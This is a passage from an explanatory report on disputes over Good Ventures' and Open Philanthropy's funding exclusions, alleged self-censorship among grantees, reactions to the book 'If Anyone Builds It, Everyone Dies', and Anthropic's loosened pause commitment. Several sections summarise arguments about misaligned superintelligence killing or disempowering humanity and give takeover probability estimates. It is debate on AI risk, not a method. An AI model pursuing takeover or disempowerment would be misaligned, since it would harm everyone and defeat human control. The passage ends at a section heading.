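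Habryka rejected this description. He said rationalists would not dismiss someone's argument about one subject because of that person's shunned opinions on another, but that this was very different from welcoming the person into the community, which was highly selective about whom it respected. Another commenter saw no more provocation for its own sake on LessWrong than on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter also thought it unfair to blame rationalists for Manifest, considering it about as much an effective altruist event as a rationalist one.

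How much Moskovitz had paid for this platform is debatable. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one of Manifest's organisers wrote that the conference had never received Open Philanthropy money, and guessed that its choice of speakers had made it too great a reputational risk. Manifest was connected to Open Philanthropy through Lightcone, which rented it the venue, but seven eighths of Open Philanthropy's 2023 money for Lightcone was for LessWrong and exploratory projects. Lightcone also helped with the conference itself. Austin Chen, one of Manifest's founders, said that he had the idea while walking around Lighthaven, and that Habryka supported it enthusiastically and guided an inexperienced team through layout, catering and security.

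The dispute over Manifest's speakers is also unlikely to have caused the exclusions by itself. Good Ventures had already notified the affected grantees by 14 June, and the dispute would not have led it to stop funding shrimp welfare.

Habryka replied that a good forum or venue nearly always gives space to people its creators strongly disagree with. He wrote that he found some LessWrong users despicable, but that his job was to let other people form their own opinions of them. He also argued that refusing to fund such places has consequences. Good Ventures was paying for rapid growth in AI safety, and he thought that growth could do damage without institutions where newcomers could argue and coordinate, much as a company can ruin itself by hiring people faster than it can train them.

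Moskovitz replied that he had long accepted that he would not live up to Habryka's values. The disagreement remained, and evidence seems unlikely to settle it, because Habryka judged a venue by whether it produced good thinking overall, while Moskovitz held himself partly responsible for each guest.

### Unusual ideas and other donors

They also disagreed about whether unusual ideas attract money or drive it away. Habryka believed that strange and neglected questions had brought in the field's best people and some of its richest supporters, including Buterin, McCaleb and Jaan Tallinn. He pointed to research on wild animal suffering, decision theory and copying minds into computers, and to institutions such as MIRI, LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He expected fewer thoughtful people to join if the largest funder abandoned such work. A commenter on animal welfare made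 a similar point about shrimp, arguing that effective altruists had found some of the most cost-effective interventions only because they had ignored appearances for a decade, while other animal groups were already running the more conventional campaigns.

Moskovitz thought the movement's declining appeal to other funders was connected to its taking on more unusual causes. He found it hard to believe that Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy, and suggested that a different history might have produced a much larger coalition. He also told Habryka to treat Moskovitz's own withdrawal as evidence. In his view, the rationalists had put off a sympathetic donor, and Habryka seemed to have concluded that the donor was wrong.

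Habryka later accepted that some change of mind was appropriate. The kind of integrity he valued had failed to appeal to someone like Moskovitz, and he called this important evidence. But he also believed that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were quite bad for the world, a view he expected most readers to reject, so he did not see pleasing their main donor as a clear sign of success.

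The gifts to Lightcone give both Habryka and Moskovitz some support. Buterin and McCaleb funded rationalist work after Open Philanthropy cut back, which fits Habryka's theory. But their $2 million did not replace what Lightcone had lost, and gifts from a few donors who like unusual ideas don't show how many others stayed away because of those ideas. FTX's collapse also harmed the movement's reputation in the same period, which is another possible explanation for the loss of interest Moskovitz observed among other funders.

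### Too few funders

Habryka and Moskovitz came closest to agreeing on the shortage of funders, though Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had helped create it. For years he had worked on projects to bring other donors into the field, including the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to divide its money, and Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to let donors other than Tallinn use the same method. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to support these projects and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them.

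A sceptical reader asked why Open Philanthropy should have paid, since Tallinn was already a willing donor and a fund that depended on Open Philanthropy would not have been independent. Habryka answered that he had wanted help with development and running costs, not money to give away, but he conceded that it was not crazy to leave those costs to Tallinn. He said most of the discouragement had come through casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. His claim of discouragement is therefore hard to check, though the 2023 exit grant shows that Open Philanthropy chose to stop funding this side of Lightcone's work.

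Moskovitz did not contest the story. He was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged Habryka, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost. When FTX began giving, he felt the field was finally gaining more funders, and after FTX collapsed he became fixated on the problem again. He wanted other people to fund the work he was leaving, including digital minds research, which he still considered morally serious. A small project could then have a funder who believed in it and would defend it.

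Habryka doubted that new donors should work through Open Philanthropy. He thought its staff would keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation, perhaps without meaning to, whoever supplied the money. He recommended that some of the staff leave and start a separate organization if a donor arrived with more than about $200 million. Moskovitz replied that he had power over Open Philanthropy because it had no alternative to his money, not because of his board seats, and that he would be happy to give up his place on the board. Berger said Open Philanthropy was already willing to work on the excluded areas with other donors. One anonymous commenter had heard that its staff were told more bluntly that they were not doing this work anymore.

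Both have since proved partly right. Other donors were willing to use Open Philanthropy, which went on to direct large sums from them. But Moskovitz and Tuna still sat on its boards in 2025, and the new money did not restore Lightcone's funding.

### The October 2025 update

On 1 October 2025, a comment under Berger's post announced that Good Ventures had reopened some of the excluded areas. It would now support work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended, though the staff had not yet decided which program should handle it or whether to invite applications. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy and some smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, which study how humanity's long-term future might unfold. Open Philanthropy did not consider the change very large, because it was increasingly able to take such projects to other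 donors.

| Area | Evidence that Good Ventures restricted it in 2024 | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger named it | Open again |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | A grantee reported losing funding | Not mentioned |
| Rationalist community building | Habryka described it, and Moskovitz's comments agree | Not mentioned |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Habryka reported it from conversations with staff | Wider range, case by case |
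| Macrostrategy and futurism | The 2025 update implies it | Case by case |

The update bears on an argument about politics that began in 2024. After talking to several people at or near Open Philanthropy, Habryka had claimed that it was very reluctant to fund anything associated with the American right. A senior figure in effective altruism replied only, "This is false." Others looked for counterexamples and found grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian origins, a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union for criminal justice work, and support for a conservative-leaning think tank in Norway. Habryka considered the Norwegian example irrelevant to American politics.

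These examples show that Open Philanthropy had funded the right, but the only dated one came before the 2024 change. Habryka had an AI model search the 2024 grants, and it found none to right-leaning American groups, though the year was not over and the model made some odd political classifications. If Good Ventures agreed in 2025 to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, it must have considered a narrower range before. Habryka was therefore right that there had been a restriction, at least in AI policy, but his broader claim remains unproven.

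Lightcone did not benefit from the reopening, as far as Habryka could tell. In his December 2025 appeal he wrote that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, "appears to continue to have some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone Infrastructure. He needed about $2 million to keep the organization going through 2026, and expected to close it and start selling Lighthaven if he raised less than $1.4 million.

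Moskovitz resumed some dealings with Lightcone in 2026, as a donor to Lightcone Commons. But donors to that program fund the projects its evaluators recommend, which is different from funding LessWrong or Lighthaven.

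## Habryka's claim that the funder's caution shapes what grantees say

Good Ventures' 2024 exclusions cut funding to a small part of the field. Habryka thought they also changed how the remaining grantees behaved, because those grantees could see what kind of people had lost their funding. He argued this in a long LessWrong comment, written between Good Ventures' announcement in June and the US presidential election in November. He was replying to a user who no longer trusted Open Philanthropy on AI safety, partly because it seemed reluctant to oppose the AI companies, and he thought the problem was much broader than that.

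Habryka began by warning that he was speculating about people who had reasons to make their motives hard to read. He was confident about the broad trends, but thought he was more likely than usual to be wrong.

### Taking the hint

Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff favoured people who seemed unlikely to embarrass the funder or strain Moskovitz's relationships with others. Anyone else got less and less money, or none, so the grantees who lasted were those who noticed this and adapted. He thought the staff would never tell grantees outright what to say, because an explicit demand could itself become a scandal. He also thought many staff misjudged how cautious their own leaders were.

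Habryka believed the staff couldn't even say clearly what they were unable to fund, because doing so might make people annoyed with Moskovitz. He called the result "a terrible fog". Moskovitz had similarly said that he didn't discuss his decisions because critics would use each detail against him.

Vague limits can silence more people than clear ones. Suppose a donor objects to one of five controversial positions on AI policy. Grantees who know which one can argue freely for the other four, but careful grantees who don't know will avoid all five. This could happen even if nobody at Good Ventures wanted it.

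Habryka tried to list what was off limits to grantees. Besides the areas that Good Ventures was known to have left, he included human genetic engineering and reproductive technology. He guessed that most public communication about AI was also off limits unless it closely matched the funder's goals. He was less worried about criticism of AI companies. He thought grantees could attack OpenAI fairly safely after the crisis of November 2023, and that attacking Anthropic was only slightly risky.

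Another critic in the same discussion, who minded political tact less than Habryka did, claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy intervene more directly, by trying to block or restrain people who wanted to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. Its staff apparently thought these people were too inexperienced and might do harm. The critic also described a culture of checking with others before saying or doing anything, but thought the blocking had eased over time and that some of it may have prevented real damage. The critic named no cases, so readers can't check whether the staff were suppressing the message or only doubted the people delivering it.

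### Checking the list of the unfundable

Habryka said he couldn't think of anyone who had created or shaped the fields of AI safety or rationality and could still get money from Open Philanthropy. His examples of people who couldn't included Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Scott Garrabrant and Daniel Kokotajlo. He also listed organizations, including MIRI, Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. He guessed that Scott Alexander couldn't get funding either.

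He added in a note that by "unable to get funding" he meant unable to get it for the work these people considered most important. This makes the claim more reasonable and much harder to test, because a grant for their other work would not count against it.

| Name | Habryka's view in 2024 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | Could not get a grant | Good Ventures' 2024 decision ruled it out |
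| MIRI | Could not get a grant | Its last grant came in February 2020 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Could not get a grant | It closed in April 2024 and could not apply |
| SPARC and ESPR, summer programs for teenagers | Could not get a grant | Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community building for minors |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano | No current grant, because of conflicts of interest | It received money in March 2022 |
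| METR | Mostly avoiding the money because of conflicts of interest | Another user counted it among the funder's main technical grantees |
| Redwood Research | Probably could not get a grant, but very uncertain | He later gave even odds on whether the funder would reject its head, Buck Shlegeris |
| Joe Carlsmith | Could not get a grant | He was on Open Philanthropy's staff until November 2025 |

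Lightcone is the clearest case. The funder had other possible reasons for refusing several of the others, and it paid Carlsmith a salary. The evidence for the policy on minors comes from *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, where someone who had run Leaf, a program for teenagers, for several years reported that the policy was partly why Leaf was short of money. Habryka blamed the blacklist for SPARC and ESPR losing their funding, but a general rule about teenagers would have had the same effect.

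Habryka gave some counterexamples himself. He granted that Carl Shulman could probably get money, and that Christiano could too but had been avoiding it. He named two research groups he liked that Open Philanthropy had funded fairly recently, FAR AI and AI Impacts. It seemed to him that the funder had pushed FAR AI to train newcomers instead of doing research it considered important. He thought AI Impacts might lose its funding because it wanted to study whether AI systems have feelings.

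A reader objected that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC in 2022. Habryka answered that it had funded almost everyone on his list that year, directly or indirectly, and that his claim was about what the funder had become since then. That is a fair answer, but it left him only a few months of grants as evidence. Another reader, who worked at an AI company, called the list "just obviously false", because many early safety researchers now worked at companies or in government and did not need grants. This did little to reassure Habryka, who thought the companies' incentives were worse.

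Public grant records are most useful as evidence when they show that a grant was made. Habryka claimed that an organization associated with an excluded idea could lose its funding for everything else, though he also reported that staff might make exceptions if the excluded work was a small part of what it did. Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. Yet Open Philanthropy's grant database lists support for the group's global health and development team alongside grants labelled 2025. If Good Ventures paid for that support, it was willing to fund an organization whose other work it had dropped.

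A missing payment is much weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy doesn't publish applications, so outsiders can't tell whether MIRI, Hanson or Garrabrant asked for anything after June 2024. Some of its AI grants are also private. Manifund based its estimates on the public grants and did not know the total of the private ones.

### The podcast and Open Philanthropy's response

In 2025 Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton released *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, an interview with Habryka. He said a project now had to be obviously low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

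If he is right, a safe project can lose its grant because its safety takes some explaining. For example, a conference might have a good reason to invite a notorious speaker. A program officer who could talk to the donor would explain the reason, and the donor might accept it. Without that conversation, the officer has to predict how the conference will look to someone who hasn't heard the reason, so organizers who understand this will leave out the speaker.

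Moskovitz had confirmed part of this in 2024, when he said that he didn't have time to examine projects individually and didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement of them enough. It is less certain that staff had no way to argue for an exception. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said that Habryka was unhappy about this too. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which they read out at the end. Its staff were therefore not asked follow-up questions about how often they had tried to change the donors' minds.

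Listeners disputed Habryka's account of Moskovitz's motives. In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one commenter pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected reputation as the whole explanation. Habryka thought Moskovitz had confirmed "the broad strokes" while objecting to particular misreadings. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the announcement, who admitted knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz's objection was mainly moral because he did not want to support views he considered racist.

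Grantees have a reason to be careful whether the donor is embarrassed or appalled, since they lose the money either way. The donor's motive matters more for how far the caution spreads. People can often work out what a donor finds immoral and argue freely about everything else. It is much harder to predict what will embarrass a donor, because that depends on what journalists and political opponents choose to attack.

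Habryka put only part of the blame on the donors. When a LessWrong reader summarized him as saying that Open Philanthropy would do a fine job without Good Ventures' limits, he disagreed. He thought the organization's overall effect was bad even after accounting for those limits, though he was much less confident of this. He guessed that Open Philanthropy would probably have been good for the world if Karnofsky had continued to lead it.

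### Muehlhauser's answer

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had answered many of these claims on 14 November 2024 in a list of misconceptions posted in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, and that most guesses he had heard about why were wrong. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. It also advised more than 20 other donors, who in the past year had given tens of millions of dollars to organizations working on global catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

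The other donors matter because a grantee who can replace Good Ventures' money has less reason to be careful. Habryka thought they gave too little to make much difference, and put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95 percent or more. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Coefficient Giving later reported directing over $100 million from other donors in 2024. Using Habryka's figure of about $600 million a year from Good Ventures, its share would be about 86 percent. Habryka wanted to leave out money that the other donors would have given anyway. If half of the $100 million is left out, the share is about 92 percent. Habryka's estimate was a little high, but most grantees still depended on one couple's approval. He accepted that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance.

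Muehlhauser also wrote that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies, and that he wished it happened more often. When people doubted him, he posted 32 examples in January 2025 that a colleague had collected. Habryka doubted that one of the journalists on the list was a grantee. The colleague checked again and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded her or another journalist on the list, and Muehlhauser corrected the mistake. Six of the other examples came from Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, the group Habryka had described as unhappy with the funder's pressure.

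These examples show that grantees could attack AI companies in public and keep their funding, but Habryka already thought that was fairly safe. In his reply to Muehlhauser's note, he guessed that the main risk was in criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy was much less risky. None of Muehlhauser's examples tests that guess. They were also a convenience sample, so they can't show how many other grantees kept quiet.

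### Right-of-centre policy work

The best-documented limit concerns politics. In his 2024 comment, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He expected that AI policy groups would avoid working with the right for fear of losing all their funding, and that this would make AI a partisan issue.

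A reader mentioned the Horizon Fellowship, a program funded by Open Philanthropy that places fellows in both parties' congressional offices. Habryka replied that openly bipartisan work was acceptable, especially from a discreet organization. But he thought, though nobody has tested this, that Horizon's funding would be at risk if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the program, but not if the fellow became a prominent Democrat.

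Muehlhauser described the funder very differently in his note. He wrote that almost all the American work it funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, that work with conservative audiences was "especially urgent and neglected", and that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects "to several funders". A reader asked whether it meant anything that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that it did, because Good Ventures had said some time before that it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries fuzzy and a long way from what Habryka had alleged. Someone asked which kinds he meant, but the thread contains no answer.

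The confirmed limit is close to a wording that Habryka had offered earlier. After a senior effective altruist flatly denied his claim in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Habryka suggested that a better denial would have said that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political organizations, but that he was wrong to call this a hard line. Habryka had therefore overstated a real limit, which the flat denial hid. Organizations learned of the limit from an official source only because a reader noticed an omission, which is some evidence for Habryka's "fog".

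It is less clear that the limit changed what anyone did. Muehlhauser said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-centre work on AI risk, and that his team had searched for years and found few projects good enough. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do such work because of its own earlier choices. A founder who believed the largest funder was closed to conservatives might never have applied, which would have looked to Muehlhauser's team like a shortage of good projects.

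### Why self-censorship is hard to prove

A grantee who deletes a paragraph before publishing leaves no public trace, and neither does a founder who chooses a safer project. The people who know about such decisions have the same reasons to keep quiet. Habryka said he felt uncomfortable sharing details about organizations he had heard about in private, so outsiders can't check what may be his best evidence.

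People can also hold back for reasons unrelated to money. In December 2024 Muehlhauser responded to Yudkowsky's suspicion that effective altruists soften their warnings to suit "polite company". He said that since 2010 his own view, before deferring to others, had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He thought he sounded milder than Yudkowsky because he was less sure that anyone could predict such things. A user called titotal said social pressure inside effective altruism pushed the other way, leading people who privately thought AI risk was nonsense to express polite concern. Another user said people at both ends of any range of opinion tend to feel silenced. Matthew Barnett, a sceptic, said others had mostly ignored his arguments but had not censored him.

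Rejections are weak evidence too, because most applicants fail. Even if a funder accepted 20 percent of ordinary applicants and only 10 percent of outspoken ones, a researcher would need about 200 applicants of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The field probably doesn't contain 200 outspoken critics of Good Ventures who have applied for its money.

The grant histories of known critics are also ambiguous. MIRI received no new grant after Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's forecast in 2021, but Open Philanthropy had doubted MIRI's research since 2016. Habryka criticized Moskovitz after losing his funding. A better test would pair each critic with a similar grantee who stayed quiet and compare their next renewals.

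An anonymous survey could measure silence more directly, especially if an outside body ran it and also questioned organizations that had never taken Good Ventures' money. Researchers who study embarrassing behaviour sometimes give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many apply to them. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have held back public criticism of a funder". The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who have held back criticism, without anyone having to admit it individually. With 100 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the estimate could be off by nearly 30 percentage points, so the survey would detect only widespread silence.

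The checking that the second LessWrong critic described should be easier to document than silence. If grantees sent drafts to Open Philanthropy's staff before publishing, their emails and marked-up documents would show what the staff asked them to change. A few such documents from different organizations would be stronger evidence than any list of people who had no grant. Good Ventures' decision in October 2025 to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work offers another test. If existing grantees soon began publishing for conservative audiences or hiring Republicans, the earlier limit may have held them back, although the Republican victory in the 2024 election had already given them reason to do both.

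## The 2025 and 2026 arguments over candour and Anthropic

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took MIRI's case to the public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Effective altruists disagreed about whether the book was right, and soon they and MIRI were arguing about honesty. MIRI's side suspected that people were downplaying a danger they privately thought serious. Some effective altruists thought MIRI's staff could not describe an opponent's view accurately. By April 2026 the argument had turned to Anthropic, where Karnofsky and many other effective altruists now worked.

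### The book and its reviewers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, so governments should make it illegal for companies to continue as they have. They want an international treaty that tracks the most advanced chips. Bensinger said people often mistake this proposal for a ban on owning more than eight graphics processors. Eight of the best chips of 2024 is a suggested threshold at which monitors would start checking what the owner does with them. Such chips cost about $30,000 each and run in data centres, so the rule would not affect home computers.

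The book sold well at first. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it had reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart, and second in Britain. Reviewers close to effective altruism had reservations. Shlegeris thought the first two parts were the best explanation of the danger for a general audience, but he wasn't persuaded of the main claim and advised readers to skip the last part, on what to do. Collier's *More Was Possible* called the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent". The journalist Kelsey Piper agreed with about half of the case in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, but thought the authors claimed more than they had proved. The effective altruist blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 percent. Harms,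 a researcher at MIRI, disputed his reasoning but praised his good faith and thought he had got the most important part right.

Zach Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, is also a trustee of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. He thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for bringing AI safety into the mainstream, but said they were wrong that doom was inevitable. They believe people can avoid it by not building superhuman AI, and critics on LessWrong doubted that Robinson had read the book. He cited 2022 estimates by superforecasters and AI researchers of a 0.4 to 3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. He added that most people would not accept even a 0.3 percent chance of their loved ones dying, but he did not conclude that anyone should stop building AI. He worried that certainty about extinction would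 make people ignore AI's benefits and its other dangers, such as authoritarian power grabs.

One critic answered that a pause would only postpone the benefits. Another reader replied that whoever controlled the world's chips during a pause could use them to become a permanent dictator.

### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's mistake

MacAskill published his review on X, where it drew more than 100,000 views. He was disappointed because he had expected the book to present the strongest version of its case, updated for recent AI.

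Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented birth control. Similarly, what an AI ends up wanting may be related to its training in complicated and unpredictable ways. MacAskill accepted that the comparison illustrates how training can go wrong, but not that it shows how hard the problem is, partly because developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many different situations. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align the next. He called the proposed ban extremely unlikely and possibly harmful, since stopping the leading companies would let others catch up and leave more companies in the race when it resumed.

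Bensinger replied that month in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He took MacAskill to be more or less asking governments to sit back and let companies build superintelligence. He thought this meant hoping that alignment is fairly easy, that there will be time to work on it, that the careful companies won't blunder, that the careless ones will behave or be stopped, and that the winners will use their power wisely. Bensinger said he was not committing the multiple stage fallacy, the error MIRI had accused Carlsmith of making. But he thought nobody could be more than 90 percent sure that all these hopes would come true, and that no one would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

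He also thought slower progress would help much less than MacAskill hoped. AI advances gradually in the book's own disaster story. Bensinger compared the difference between gradual and sudden progress to the difference between driving off a 200-foot cliff and a 2,000-foot one. In 2018 Christiano, who had done the most to popularize the expectation of gradual progress, put the chance of a sudden leap at 30 percent. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later did.

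Bensinger badly misdescribed MacAskill's views. Shlegeris, who knew those views, privately asked Bensinger whether he hadn't understood that MacAskill feared an AI takeover and wanted regulation to prevent it. MacAskill had written that the risk was "enormously important". Bensinger said he had barely noticed the line. He remembered MacAskill as an optimist and thought the phrase might be a polite way of describing a one in 10,000 chance. Shlegeris said people at MIRI often made this kind of mistake, taking a statement that things will probably go well because of some consideration as a claim that a plan guarantees success. He had also asked AI models to compare Bensinger's summary with the review, and they found the summary unfair from the text alone.

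MacAskill then said he thought an AI takeover was perhaps 1 to 10 percent likely, though his broader strategic picture allowed for anything from 1 to 40 percent. He favoured pursuing many helpful measures at once, including ways to slow the period when AI speeds up its own development, and called this an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He supported government monitoring of computing power and conceded that he had worded his sentence about it poorly. Habryka had already suggested that the wording was poor, though he disliked the review for other reasons.

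So Shlegeris was right about the misreading, but Bensinger also had reason to complain about the review. He told Shlegeris that he would have felt dramatically better about it if MacAskill had added one sentence saying that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. MacAskill later wrote in a forum comment that he was "very happy to say" this, and that the current situation was crazy, but the comment probably reached far fewer people than the review. He also leaned toward thinking that faster AI development at that moment was mildly good, because it would alert society sooner and spread the dangerous period over a longer time. His upper figure of 10 percent matches the risk on Bensinger's plane, so a correct reading would not have removed the disagreement.

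Their disagreement was mainly about whether modest measures could together be enough. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that safety work, even with help from AI, would be insufficient and that only a global ban could make a meaningful difference. A reader asked him how small measures could together delay AI by decades or make a superintelligence safe. Shlegeris thought reviewers could fairly attack the book's strongest claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasize it over weaker claims that would justify much of the same policy.

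### The charge against effective altruism's leaders

The 2026 argument started when someone asked Bensinger what effective altruists had done badly on AI risk. He accused them of treating every statement as a strategic move instead of reporting what they thought. He also accused them of selective modesty, by which he meant appealing to uncertainty or respectable opinion whenever an argument led to an unwelcome conclusion.

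He said that "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" expected vastly superhuman AI soon but refused to speculate about dangers that nobody could observe yet. He said they demanded proof from anyone who doubted that alignment was manageable or who thought governments could agree to stop. In his view, they also played down their fears to gain influence for later, but always found reasons not to use it yet.

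Bensinger's complaint about the burden of proof is easiest to see in engineering, where the builder of a bridge has to show that it will stand and the public doesn't have to prove that it will fall. He thought ordinary scientists, who are bad at political games and often know it, would have described the danger more honestly than effective altruists had.

Scott Alexander replied that the accusation was false. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50 percent on his blog, called the situation "terrifying", and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He had also wished for five to ten more years before AGI, but saw no way to get them while geopolitical rivals were building it too. Alexander thought both men had been candid and simply disagreed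 with MIRI that only a pause could work.

Alexander wanted people to try every desperate strategy at once. He thought MIRI and a few allies, such as the protest group PauseAI, were sabotaging every other strategy to force people into their own. He felt like a chump for cooperating with people who attacked their allies while Sam Altman built AGI anyway. He argued that if MIRI had prevailed, Anthropic would not exist and the leading companies would have had no serious alignment teams. In his view, the couple of years gained would have been useless because people would have woken up to the danger correspondingly later.

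Habryka proposed a different history. He thought more than 200 people worried about AI had gone to work at Anthropic or tried to gain influence inside OpenAI, and that they could instead have drafted treaties, briefed members of Congress and explained the danger to the public. Alexander's history depends on safety teams inside companies achieving a lot, while Habryka's depends on governments having been willing to listen. Neither gave evidence that would settle which history is closer to the truth. Another commenter objected to the idea of trying everything, because some strategies can undermine others. If researchers fix the problems that would have stopped a company from releasing a model, the company may release it with problems nobody has noticed.

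### Whom the charge fits

Shlegeris thought both men were confused. He guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to Open Philanthropy's people about these issues. He distinguished Anthropic's leaders from people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, such as Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, and considered whether each charge applied to either group.

| Bensinger's charge | Anthropic's leaders | Open Philanthropy's AI staff |
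|---|---|---|
| They won't reason about dangers that nobody can see yet | A reasonable description | False, since they had worked through such dangers for years |
| They demand proof only from pessimists about alignment and optimists about treaties | Somewhat fair | False |
| They coordinate to play down the danger | Not very accurate, since they don't see themselves as coordinating with other safety advocates | False, since he had never felt such pressure from them |

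Open Philanthropy has funded Shlegeris's group, so he is not neutral. But he also criticized Anthropic, calling Amodei's views on takeover "indefensible on the merits". He rejected Alexander's claim of sabotage. He thought MIRI and PauseAI attacked other safety work because they sincerely believed it was bad, and that MIRI spent very little effort on such attacks. A PauseAI volunteer in Britain said the group there spent essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates.

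Habryka thought Shlegeris had defended the wrong people, since almost none of those he listed still worked at the funder. He thought the description fitted Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, as well as what he guessed Berger and Robinson believed. He estimated that about 55 percent of effective altruism's safety workers, weighted by talent, worked at Anthropic, and so thought it made sense to treat the groups as closely connected. Others doubted the figure, which came from his own spreadsheets. One reader pointed out that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic and marriage to one of its founders do not prove that Open Philanthropy shares Anthropic's views, any more than Muehlhauser's move from MIRI proves that it shares MIRI's.

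He also claimed that Cotra had once said things resembling Bensinger's first and third charges. Another participant had an AI model search her writings, and it found little beyond caveats, such as her request that people not share her draft forecast widely. Habryka was about 75 percent confident that better examples existed in writing, but he did not look for them, so the accusation against Cotra is unsupported.

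Alexander's reply upset Habryka so much that he talked about giving up his work. Habryka called it "gaslighting" to tell people that nobody suffers for speaking openly. He believed Coefficient Giving had cut off grantees for not communicating the way Moskovitz wanted, and he said invitations to some of the field's private gatherings depended on the same thing. Shlegeris thought this misdescribed the funder's decisions, though he regretted that it had stopped funding Lightcone. When Bensinger made his charges, MIRI had less to lose than a current grantee because its last grant from the funder was in 2020.

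Bensinger apologized to Shlegeris. He said he had written the post quickly, had blurred Amodei's present opinions with older habits in the movement, and had phrased other people's views sarcastically to expose their flaws. He said he had not meant to criticize all of Open Philanthropy's staff and accepted that many were reasonable. He was unsure how much MIRI and the rationalists were to blame for the culture he disliked. But he did not withdraw his criticism of Anthropic's public messaging or of Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI. Alexander apologized too, for treating remarks by individual MIRI employees as the organization's strategy, after Yudkowsky told him they weren't.

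### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Bensinger was angry at Anthropic partly over its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. In the first version, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it loosened that promise in early 2026. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, publicly defended the change. Bensinger described this as defending Anthropic "ditching its core safety commitments", and he cited a critical reply by Aysja Johnson as a sign that Karnofsky was not always as candid as Alexander believed.

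A serious argument for such a change is that if one company stops while its competitors continue, the world may get equally dangerous AI from less careful people. Yudkowsky made almost the same point about DeepMind in 2022. When Karnofsky said the world would probably pause if everyone agreed with him, he was also talking about a pause by everyone. Someone can therefore consistently favour a general halt and support releasing one company from a promise to halt alone.

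That argument does not excuse having made the promise. Some people may have joined Anthropic, or trusted it more than its competitors, because of a commitment that its leaders later decided was unwise. Bensinger said Anthropic had lied to the public by presenting the policy as binding. To show that, he would need evidence that its leaders never meant to keep the promise, or knew that people misunderstood how easily they could change it, and he offered none in the exchange. He also accused the company of misleading its investors by saying it would not speed up progress in AI, again without setting out the evidence.

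Critics of the revision can conclude, without proving that anyone lied, that a company's voluntary promise to stop is weakest when stopping would be expensive, which is when others most need to rely on it. MIRI's case for a treaty depends partly on this.

### What the leaders had said in public

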